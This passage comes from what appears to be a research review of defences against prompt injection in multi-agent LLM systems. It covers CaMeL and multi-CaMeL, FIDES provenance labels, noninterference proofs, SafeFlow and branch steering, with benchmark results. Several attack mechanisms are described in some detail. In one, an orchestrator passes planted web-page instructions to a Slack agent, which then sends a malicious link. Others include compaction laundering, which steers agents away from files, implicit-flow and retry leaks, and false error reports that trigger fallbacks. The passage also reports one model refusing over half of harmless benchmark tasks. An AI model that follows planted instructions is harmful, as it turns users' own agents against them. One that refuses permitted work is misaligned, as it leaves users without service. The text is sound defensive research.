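Suppose Aᵢ has a parent, Aⱼ. By part (i), there is an instruction q that makes Aᵢ call the untrusted tool and return the result to Aⱼ. Part (ii) applies to Aⱼ, with Aᵢ as both the first and second tool. Some instruction therefore makes Aⱼ call Aᵢ with q, then call Aᵢ again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. The second plan Aᵢ writes therefore depends on untrusted data.

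The parent case is more surprising because the text returns to the agent that first read it. For example, a user might ask an orchestrator to have the web agent read a page, then have it look into whatever the page recommends. The web agent's planner never sees the page during the first task, but it receives part of the page as an order from its user in the second.

The published proof omits a small step, which is to show how the real user can instruct Aᵢ when it is deep in the tree. The user cannot do so directly, but part (ii) lets each agent pass any chosen instruction down to the next one.

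Integrity is a property of a system across all requests, so a single bad request is enough to break it. The proof shows that such a request exists, but not how often ordinary requests have this form. Any dependence on untrusted data also counts as a violation, even if the data can change only the name of a restaurant in a booking. Whether an attacker can turn the dependence into a harmful action depends on how the child's planner responds and what tools the child has.

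Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that running two conventional programs side by side can leak secrets even when each meets a widely used standard against leaks. Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of AI agents, under a definition of safety based on which programs an agent might run.

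Peters-Gill and colleagues present their counterexample as support for earlier arguments that security has to cover the whole system, including those in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). The second paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security outside it. CaMeL already does this within one agent, but the counterexample shows that the security boundary has to enclose all the agents together.

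### Separate channels for instructions and data

The repair that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, multi-CaMeL, changes how a parent calls a child. In the original system, the parent sends a single message. In multi-CaMeL, it sends an instruction, which the child's planner reads, and a separate set of named values, which the planner does not see. In the job-applicant example, the orchestrator's last call would change like this:

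```
# CaMeL on each agent
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)

# multi-CaMeL
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the provided content to Julie via Slack.",
    variables = {"content": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner now reads only the fixed sentence, and its program would look something like this:

```
content = get_variable("content")
send_slack_message("Julie", content)
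```

The summary may still contain the planted instruction, in which case Julie gets a strange message. But the program has no line that sends an email, so no text in the summary can make it send one.

The orchestrator's planner has instructions to put anything that came from a tool into the second channel, but the guarantee does not rely on its obedience. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, enforces two rules:

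- The instruction to a child must not depend on any tool output.
- When a value passes between agents, its record of where it came from and who may read it goes along with it.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine the root agent's plan, including every instruction in it. Each child therefore also plans from trusted input alone, and so do the children's children. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's plan gives one large plan for the whole system, which no untrusted text has influenced. The earlier proof no longer applies, because the parent cannot pass on an instruction that depends on an untrusted tool, though it can still pass on data that does.

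Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the system follows. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach.

The second rule matters only when security policies are enabled. Suppose a policy forbids sending applicants' details outside the company. The notification agent can apply that policy only if it is told that the content came from the applicant database, and the second rule provides that information.

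One published run shows how a planner can work within the rules. The user asks which sensors on an industrial chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. The orchestrator's program requests the chiller's sensors from one agent, then passes the answer to a second agent as a value named "available_sensors", with a fixed instruction to pick out the relevant ones. The planner wrote that instruction before receiving any sensor names. It also included a fallback that would send the second agent a simpler question if the first attempt returned an error. The system correctly worked through all 12 sensors and reported 10 as potentially relevant.

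Multi-CaMeL does not generate a new program when one fails, so the planner has to include any such fallback in advance.

The first rule is also stricter than the threat requires, because it covers every tool output, including output from sources that the user trusts.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) takes a complementary approach. As in *AgentCap*, an agent can delegate only authority that it holds, and each grant limits the purpose, the operations and where data may go. In the job-applicant example, a grant limited to Slack would block the extra email even after an attack had misled the notification agent's planner, but it would not stop the agent from following a laundered instruction to misuse Slack.

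### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo to measure the effect of the repair. It uses AgentDojo's tasks and attacks but divides each setting's tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. The workplace tools, for instance, go to an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent. Dividing the tools did not make the tasks harder overall, since undefended systems completed about 68% of them on average both before and after.

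Pairing every user task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked tasks. Each model ran all of them three times, once without CaMeL, once with CaMeL on each agent, and once with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
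| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent accounts for almost all of the improvement. The remaining attack success rates of 0.5% and 0.4% correspond to about nine successful attacks in total, and Peters-Gill and colleagues traced them all to boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those attacks too.

Nine attacks are weak evidence of how common boundary laundering is. For an attack to succeed, the orchestrator has to copy untrusted text into an instruction, the agent that receives the instruction has to have the tool the attacker wants, and that agent's planner has to follow it. AgentDojo's planted texts were written before anyone was trying to meet these conditions, so any that met them did so by accident. An attacker who knew how the system divides its tools could write text aimed at the last agent in the chain, and would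 probably succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

The 0.0% attack success rate also does not prove that multi-CaMeL cannot fail. With no successes in 949 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for each model extends to 0.4%, and it applies only to attacks like those tested. For GPT-4.1, the intervals for CaMeL on each agent and for multi-CaMeL overlap. The main support for the repair is therefore the argument about plans and the worked counterexample, and the benchmark results are consistent with both.

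One of the nine successes shows the mechanism in an ordinary task. A user asked the system to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send each of them feedback on Slack. The pages contained planted instructions to send a malicious link to a third person. Each agent used CaMeL, but the orchestrator, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, pasted each page's text into its instruction to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planner twice added a message with the link.

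Peters-Gill and colleagues compare this with a multi-CaMeL run in which the attack failed and the system completed the task. The comparison is imperfect because the second run used a different planted instruction and its orchestrator wrote the feedback before any agent had visited the sites. It praised Dora's "clean design" and told Eve that her posts were engaging, although Eve's page consisted of a single sentence about hiking. The messages didn't need any text from the websites, so a planted instruction had little chance of being passed on through them. The run counts as a completed task, although the user asked for an opinion of the websites and received generic compliments.

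### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on MultiAgentDojo, without attacks, and on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about maintaining industrial equipment. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator directs four sub-agents, and a model judges the results. The researchers used only 112 of its 141 tasks because the data needed for the other 29 did not exist.

Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, in that order.

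| Model | AssetOpsBench | MultiAgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% → 67.9% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% → 79.5% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% → 48.2% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% → 50.9% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% → 26.8% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered AssetOpsBench scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered them by a further 3.2. With Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered scores by 13.4 points and the repair by a further 0.85. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the repair lowers scores only modestly, and less for better models.

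That conclusion holds for the strongest models, but results varied widely around the average loss of 3.2 points. The repair lowered GPT-4.1's score by 16.1 points and raised Flash Lite's by 6.3. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the confidence intervals for the two settings overlap for every model, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, and GPT-4.1's loss is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On MultiAgentDojo the repair lowered scores more, by 8.7 points on average, and left GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completing only about a quarter of the tasks.

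Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo need separate treatment because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it associates the benchmark with attacks. The 52 probably include any task it refused in at least one of the three settings, since it completed about 67 of the 97 without CaMeL. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version, so the repair did not lower its completion rate on them. The refusals may also have lowered the success rate of attacks against it, because an agent can't be hijacked during a task it declines.

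Most of the failures happened because the planner commits to a plan before it receives any data, as the previous section described. Even this level of performance required the experimenters to add a description of the output format to every tool, so that the planner's program could read the output correctly.

Another kind of failure occurs only in systems with several agents. Keeping the orchestrator from reading its sub-agents' reports protects it from fake reports, but also prevents it from noticing honest mistakes. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the machine or dates that the user had specified, so it returned data for a different machine or nearby dates. An ordinary orchestrator might have noticed the substitution when it read the reply, but this one had already written its program, which used the wrong data.

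### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only systems arranged as a tree, with agents communicating solely through calls and replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues think they could extend it to systems where several parents share a child, provided the child starts afresh for each parent. If the child remembered earlier conversations, its planner might read untrusted content from a previous parent. They leave open how to protect agents that communicate as equals or share a memory.

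That excludes the systems from the 2025 experiments as they stand, because their agents read a shared history. To get multi-CaMeL's guarantee, a developer would have to replace the shared history and lose the adaptability it provided.

Text can also gain trust within a single agent. Long-running coding agents replace their older history with a summary, which they then rely on as memory. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested agents whose summary included a rule against editing a certain folder by giving them a task that required editing a file there. Agents avoided the file in 98% of runs when the rule had come from the user, 92% when it had come from a tool's output, and 6% when there was no rule. An attacker could use this to steer a reviewing agent away from a file with a hidden flaw. A protocol for calls between agents does not prevent this, because no call takes place.

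The guarantee also requires the interpreter to track every dependence on a tool's output. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) showed that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of them, and multi-CaMeL inherits the fault.

Finally, all the tests ran without security policies. This was reasonable for a study of control flow, because the results would otherwise have depended on the policies chosen. But the tests therefore don't show how well the second rule of multi-CaMeL works or what drawbacks it has. Without policies, altered values remain as much of a threat as they are for a single agent.

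Policies would probably interfere with more tool calls in a system with an orchestrator than in one where agents talk directly. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how "sensitive" labels spread through different arrangements of five working agents, without using any language models. An agent that handles sensitive data stays marked as sensitive, even if it only passes the data on, and a strict policy might block its later tool calls. When four of a task's 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, the share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator than when agents communicated directly, and about four points higher in a tree with two managers.

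## Tracking where data came from

The "sensitive" labels in that simulation come from information-flow control, a method from the 1970s. Each value carries a provenance label, like the records that CaMeL attaches to values and multi-CaMeL passes between agents. Ordinary code copies the label onto anything made from that value and checks it before a sensitive call.

### How labels combine

A label usually has two parts. The integrity part records whether an outsider could have influenced the value, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses such labels for agents that call tools.

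Write a label as (i, R), where i is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted) and R is the set of permitted readers. When an agent makes one value out of two others, the result gets the combined label

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i is U if either i₁ or i₂ is U. The result is only as trustworthy as its worst source, and only people who could read both sources may read it.

Suppose Alex asks an agent to compare a competitor's web page with an unpublished sales report, and to email the comparison to a colleague, Priya. The labels would be:

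| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Sales report | Trusted | Alex and Priya |
| Comparison | Untrusted | Alex and Priya |

Before each call, FIDES can apply two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential call, such as sending an email, only if everything that led to it is trusted. The confidentiality rule allows data to go only to people who are permitted to read it.

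If the web page contains planted instructions to email the sales report to a stranger, both rules block that email. Applied strictly, the integrity rule also blocks the email to Priya that Alex requested, because the agent wrote it after reading the page. The confidentiality rule alone would allow the email to Priya. Planted text could then make it misleading, but could not cause the agent to send the sales figures to anyone else.

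### Why labels spread

Nobody can tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so everything an agent writes after reading one untrusted page is untrusted too, including calls unrelated to the page. An orchestrator that reads its sub-agents' replies would take in untrusted content early in most tasks, and every instruction it gave after that would be labelled untrusted.

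Confidentiality labels tighten in a similar way. *Information-flow control*, Microsoft's account of how it is applying the method, gives an example with no attacker. An agent is answering Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, which only the two of them may read. Marco, who has no right to see the figures yet, has asked about them in an email that only he and Alex may read. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it cannot reply to Marco on its own. The rule prevents a leak, but it would also block a harmless reply to Priya.

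When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### How FIDES limits the spread

CaMeL and FIDES both use the dual-model pattern to keep untrusted data from tainting the planner's context, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes. FIDES hides less than CaMeL, because it puts a value into a variable only if reading the value would make the label of the planner's context stricter. The planner can still read trusted results directly and choose its next step from them, so it doesn't have to write the whole program in advance.

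For example, a user might ask an agent to look through three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. Costa and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The planner fetches the emails. FIDES stores their untrusted contents in a variable.
2. The planner has a quarantined model read the variable and say whether it contains a meeting request. The software accepts only a yes or a no.
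3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details of the meeting into a second variable.
5. The planner adds the event by giving the calendar tool the name of that variable, without reading its contents.

Strictly speaking, the third step makes the planner's context untrusted, because the answer came from a stranger's email. FIDES can therefore label a value with how much information it can hold. A yes or no holds one bit, while free text has no limit. A policy can then allow a yes or no in a sensitive call but reject free text. Like an answer from the fixed list in Willison's design, a yes or no can be wrong but can't carry an instruction to the planner. The email's author can still choose the details of the event.

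FIDES also labels each argument of a call separately. A policy for sending messages could require the recipient to be trusted but let the text come from a web search. That would allow part of Alex's task to go ahead, provided the agent had kept the page out of the planner's context.

Costa and colleagues mention another option from earlier research, in which the system finds the inputs that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those inputs alone. The new response can have a less strict label. They did not use this method in FIDES.

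### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, with and without the policy checks. The table gives the share of tasks each setup completed with GPT-4o when there were no attacks, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs.

| Agent | Checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
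| Ordinary | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks provide the guarantee, and hiding data in variables reduces the number of tasks they prevent the agent from completing. With checks on, FIDES completed an average of about eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. The gap was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better.

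FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an agent with no protection. Hiding data lowered task completion by 23.7 points on average, even with the checks off. The paper's introduction gives this loss as only 6.3%, which does not match its GPT-4o results. Many of the remaining failures were intended. In several banking tasks, for instance, the agent has to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted.

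The zeros in the last column mean that no attack did anything the policies forbid. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 20 successful attacks against the ordinary agent with checks and three against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues examined these by hand and discounted them. In some, AgentDojo had counted a call that the policy blocked. In others, the attack only altered some text or did something the policies allow, such as sending a Slack message with no web link.

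Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the test could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers would use. The tests also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure how safe or useful that feature is.

### When the tool itself is harmful

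FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar defence in a setting that breaks this assumption, where an attacker has supplied one of the tools. The defence labelled the output of third-party tools as untrusted and local files as confidential, and checked these labels before each later call. The paper tested it on one model, GLM-4.6, and states that it is not the original FIDES.

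| Attacker's goal | Harmful tool called, with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal information | 82.4% | 65.9% | 20.6% |
| Make unauthorised changes | 85.7% | 64.3% | 22.9% |
| Derail the task | 80.6% | 92.9% | 11.1% |

The agent still called the harmful tool in more than 80% of runs. This is expected because the first call happens before the tool has returned anything to label. The defence acts after that call, and it prevented most of the harm from then on. Some attacks still succeeded, and Li and colleagues do not establish whether the labels, the policies or this particular implementation were at fault.

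The defence was less effective against a fourth goal, wasting the user's money. The attack raised the cost of a task to 32.4 times the normal amount without the defence, and to nine times with it. Repeated calls to an allowed tool can be expensive even when they don't move any data to the wrong place.

### Microsoft's prototypes

Microsoft has since built experimental versions into the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Labels travel in spare fields of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so software that doesn't support labels can ignore them. The Copilot version covers only some tools.

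In one attack it targets, a stranger posts an issue in a public code repository asking the agent to publish information from a private one. GitHub's tool server now marks public repositories as public and untrusted, and private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds holds both untrusted and private data, so the policy stops it from posting publicly. If it works on only one kind, it can finish without interruption.

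These labels are coarse. A private repository can contain text from outside the company, such as a customer's bug report that an employee pasted in, and the agent would then treat that text as trusted.

Microsoft's policies can also refer a call to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Microsoft's sample policy for workplace messages allows any message from a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it allows a message if every recipient already has permission to read the contents, and otherwise refers it to the user. Under a policy like this, Alex's email to Priya would go through, but planted text could also make the agent send Priya a false message, as long as the message revealed nothing she wasn't already allowed to read.

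Microsoft plans to add finer labels and use more restricted answers, such as yes or no. It also wants to work towards a shared standard for labels, and to tell the orchestrator about labels and policies so that it can avoid blocked actions when it plans.

### Noninterference

FIDES follows data that an agent copies, but not everything that someone could infer from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent reads a private medical record and books one of two clinics depending on the diagnosis. It copies nothing from the record into the booking, but anyone who sees the booking may learn the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because they think closing it would rule out almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read something secret.

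The stronger property is noninterference, which means that changing only the secret data changes nothing the public can see. For integrity, it means that changing untrusted data must not change anything labelled as trusted.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a version of this in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. The program also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step, so if an agent chooses a clinic based on a private record, the booking becomes private too. The computer-checked proofs cover any agent written in the language, including one that generates and runs its own code.

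Language models are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting situations that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ and μ′ be the probabilities of each visible result in the two cases. If every run finishes, then μ = μ′. Some runs stop early, though, for instance because a check blocks them. If d and d′ are the probabilities of stopping without a result, then

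Δ(μ, μ′) ≤ (d + d′) / 2

where Δ is half the sum of the differences between μ and μ′ over all visible results. If a tenth of the runs stop early in both cases, Δ can be at most 0.1.

For sensitive calls, control-flow integrity is a weaker guarantee than noninterference because it does not protect the account number in the tampered Acme invoice. Under noninterference, that number and any choice the program bases on it carry an untrusted label, so a payment tool that accepts only trusted input refuses the call. This works only if someone has labelled the invoice correctly and given the payment tool a check. Untrusted text can still trigger a tool that has no check.

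### Leaks in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL's labels can fail to track secrets. The first is an implicit flow, in which a decision based on a secret reveals it without copying it. CaMeL catches the simple case, where the program checks a bank balance directly to decide whether to send an email, but misses some cases where the balance affects the email through a variable.

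In a simplified form of their example, a variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program changes it to false if the balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns it a new value, so if the balance is high, "rich" keeps its public label even though its value depends on the balance. The program can then use "rich" to decide whether to send an email to an outsider.

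The LLMbda interpreter prevents the equivalent leak in its record of the conversation. It stops the program if a decision based on a secret is about to change a conversation labelled public.

The second leak uses CaMeL's retries. Whether a check blocks a program can depend on a secret, so whether each attempt stops may reveal one bit. The LLMbda theorem also permits a one-bit leak. However, CaMeL runs its retries in ordinary code outside the part that tracks labels, and each new attempt starts with a clean label, so someone who controlled the attempts could recover a long secret bit by bit. CaMeL hides some details of its error messages to reduce the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

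These are gaps in the guarantee, not attacks seen in use. Both need a program with a particular structure, and an attacker cannot write CaMeL's program through text in an email. CaMeL's default limit of ten attempts would also restrict what a single request could leak.

A third fault, which Garby and colleagues mention only briefly, may matter more for systems with several agents. When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a text template, the interpreter treats the resulting text as trusted. An orchestrator could easily build an instruction to a sub-agent this way, and multi-CaMeL relies on the interpreter to reject such instructions. Garby and colleagues did not test multi-CaMeL, so it is unclear whether its interpreter has the same fault.

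### When the plan follows the file

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner has no access to the file's contents when it writes the program. In some of the runs by Garby and colleagues, the planner worked around this by writing a small interpreter, a loop that took each instruction from the file and had a case for every available tool. The file's contents then determined which tools ran, so anyone who tampered with the file could control them.

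Control-flow integrity technically held, but the plan included every possible call, so staying within it gave no protection. Two attacks succeeded this way with policy checks off. The checks can stop such attacks because the values in each call still carry the file's untrusted label.

In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack in the banking tests, the attack needs a call that an ordinary plan for the task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attacker can reach the goal through calls already in the plan, and only the labels and policies can help.

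### CaMeL with policies on and off

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in the LLMbda calculus. Randori first tests its program in a simulated environment. Errors there reveal nothing about the user's real data, so the planner can safely learn from them. The finished program then runs once on the real accounts, which avoids the retry leak.

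Randori's planner can also endorse a value, which means relabelling it as trusted. It must write any endorsement into the program before it sees outside text. Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee, but Garby and colleagues prove that it cannot cause a secret to leak.

| System | Completed, GPT-5.2 | Completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
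| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 26 of 48 | not tested | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies stopped the few attacks that had succeeded, but cut the number of completed runs by almost half. With its checks always on, Randori completed about as many runs as CaMeL did with its policies off. A third model, Qwen3.7-plus, also completed 36 of 48 runs with Randori and resisted every attack.

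Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment specified in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels don't distinguish a legitimate request in an untrusted file from a malicious one, so the system must either refuse both or endorse both. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack.

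The comparison somewhat favours Randori, which enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. This may explain why Randori completed more runs than CaMeL even without endorsement. With MiMo-v2.5, endorsement accounts for only five of the 13 extra runs Randori completed. The 48 runs are 16 tasks repeated three times, so most completion rates have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points or more. Many of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and the tests covered only banking.

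### Carrying labels across delegation

All of these tests used single agents. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to a system in which agents hand work to one another. The paper considers the risk that the planner splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, so that no agent sees the whole task. For example, one agent reads a password file, a second rewrites the contents and a third sends an email.

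SafeFlow has seven labels: two for sensitive sources, such as credentials; four for risky actions, such as sending data outside or running code; and one for untrusted text meant to influence the planner or the choice of tools. The labels carry over at every handover, even when an agent rewrites or summarises a message. SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path that led to them. In the password example, the path runs from a credential to an outside email, so SafeFlow cancels the email.

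SafeFlow's rules for copying labels and blocking actions are ordinary code, but a model supplies much of the information they use. The model decides which labels to give the user's request, splits the request into subtasks, and reconstructs what each step was doing from messages and tool records. Dai and colleagues call this "conditional determinism", meaning that the same records always produce the same verdict, but the model may produce different records each time. If the model misses a risk at the start, the rules have no label to follow. SafeFlow is therefore partly in-band. FIDES avoids this by labelling data according to its source.

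On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. In most of these benchmarks, the user asks for something harmful. On ASB, the one that covers prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 71.8% to 11.8%.

The clearest evidence for carrying labels between agents comes from a test by Dai and colleagues. When they let only three of the seven labels pass from one agent to the next, the average attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, although SafeFlow could still recognise each risky action when it occurred.

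Attacks adapted to SafeFlow succeeded 22.7% of the time on average. They hid the signs of risk, spread the task over more agents, or disguised what a tool was doing. Planted text aimed at the model that reconstructs events had a smaller effect. The most effective kind, a false claim of authorisation, raised the success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%.

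## Steering a system within its approved plan

A plan fixed in advance limits the steps a system may take, but untrusted data can still influence which of those steps it takes. Suppose a plan includes a fallback in which the code agent converts the sales spreadsheet if the file-reading agent reports an error. An attacker who plants a false error report can trigger the fallback when nothing is wrong with the file.

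Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Unlike control-flow hijacking, in which untrusted content makes the system do something outside the trusted plan, branch steering uses only calls that the plan contains. Only the reason for making them is false, so a check for control-flow integrity does not detect it.

The earlier notation makes the gap visible. Let R(P) be the set of routes through the plan P, and r(P, U) the route that a run takes when it meets untrusted text U. Control-flow integrity guarantees that

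r(P, U) ∈ R(P), for every U

The attacker cannot change R(P), but can choose U so that r(P, U) is the most harmful route in the set. Adding a fallback normally keeps the old routes and adds new ones, which gives the attacker more options. The added risk depends on what the new routes do. For example, looking for a second copy of the file is much less dangerous than running a program.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that a plan without fallbacks is impractical because even harmless errors would break it.

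### Planning without seeing the screen

The problem is most acute for agents that operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting, so their planner has to write the whole program before anyone has looked at the screen. The program then follows a pattern they call observe, verify, act. For a user who wants the monthly weather forecast for Manchester, it might run like this:

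1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the screen, and the interpreter stores the description.
2. **Verify.** Another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction the planner wrote in advance, such as "a weather website is open". It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the branch that the plan provides for that answer. If no weather site is open, the branch might ask the vision model where the search bar is, and click there.

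The planner never sees the description, the answer or the coordinates, so it has to plan for every state the computer might be in, including a closed browser, a cookie notice that covers the page, and a click that has no effect. Foerster and colleagues added advice on these routine obstacles to the planner's standing instructions. Together, this advice and the verification step raised the share of 60 tasks completed within three attempts from 18.3% to 58.3%.

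The plans also became much larger. The table gives averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | Computer tasks, basic instructions | Computer tasks, observe, verify, act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in the largest plans are fallbacks that do not run in any given attempt. The last row matters most for security because an attacker who can fool the quarantined model can influence each of those branches.

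Foerster and colleagues see an advantage in letting a user inspect a plan before it runs. Inspection seems realistic for a plan with five tool calls, but much less so for one with 213 lines and 40 branches, since n independent yes-or-no checks in sequence allow up to 2ⁿ routes.

### What an attacker can reach

A large plan does not make every kind of harm possible. Foerster and colleagues set out what a plan must already contain for an attacker to reach different goals:

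| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | False readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to a malicious site | A search for a common item, such as a cookie notice | One |
| Make the task fail | A search for any item on the screen | One |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that submits it, in an account where the agent is logged in | At least two that agree |
| Steal data | One step that reads the data and another that sends it | At least two |
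| Add an action the plan lacks | Impossible | None would be enough |

An attacker can achieve the most serious goals only when the user's own task is sensitive. The easier goals need only a generic routine, such as handling a cookie notice, which the planner's standing instructions call for in most web tasks. The advice about cookie notices is meant to improve safety, but it also lets an outsider predict one part of the plan.

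This ranking is based on reasoning about the structure of plans. Foerster and colleagues tested attacks that sent the agent to another site or made it click the wrong link, but not attacks that transferred money or stole data.

### What the protected agent can still do

Foerster and colleagues measured the design's utility on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, in runs limited to 15 steps. With protection, the model solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first.

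The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, because five attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have changed something. But an unprotected agent would probably also fail some of these tasks if it tried them again, so part of the apparent loss is chance.

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models. UI-TARS, a small model built to operate screens, scored 24.4% in one attempt without protection and 29.0% in three attempts with protection and a separate planner. Counted in the same way, a single protected attempt scores about 22%, so the improvement depends on the extra attempts.

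CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner at every step and gives it the whole history each time. For tasks with many steps, writing the plan once, as CaMeL does, uses far fewer tokens. Within five attempts, CaMeL completed 65.0% of 60 tasks and the FIDES version completed 66.7%.

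### Asking for a second opinion

CaMeL and FIDES normally use policies to limit what altered data can do. Foerster and colleagues left these policies out because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. Instead, they tried two redundancy checks that use a second model to verify the first model's reading.

One check compares the spot the vision model chose with the page's structure, the list of elements that the browser builds from the page's code. It relies on that structure showing which elements are adverts. The other check gives the screenshot and the first model's answer to a vision model from a different company, and relies on the two models making different mistakes.

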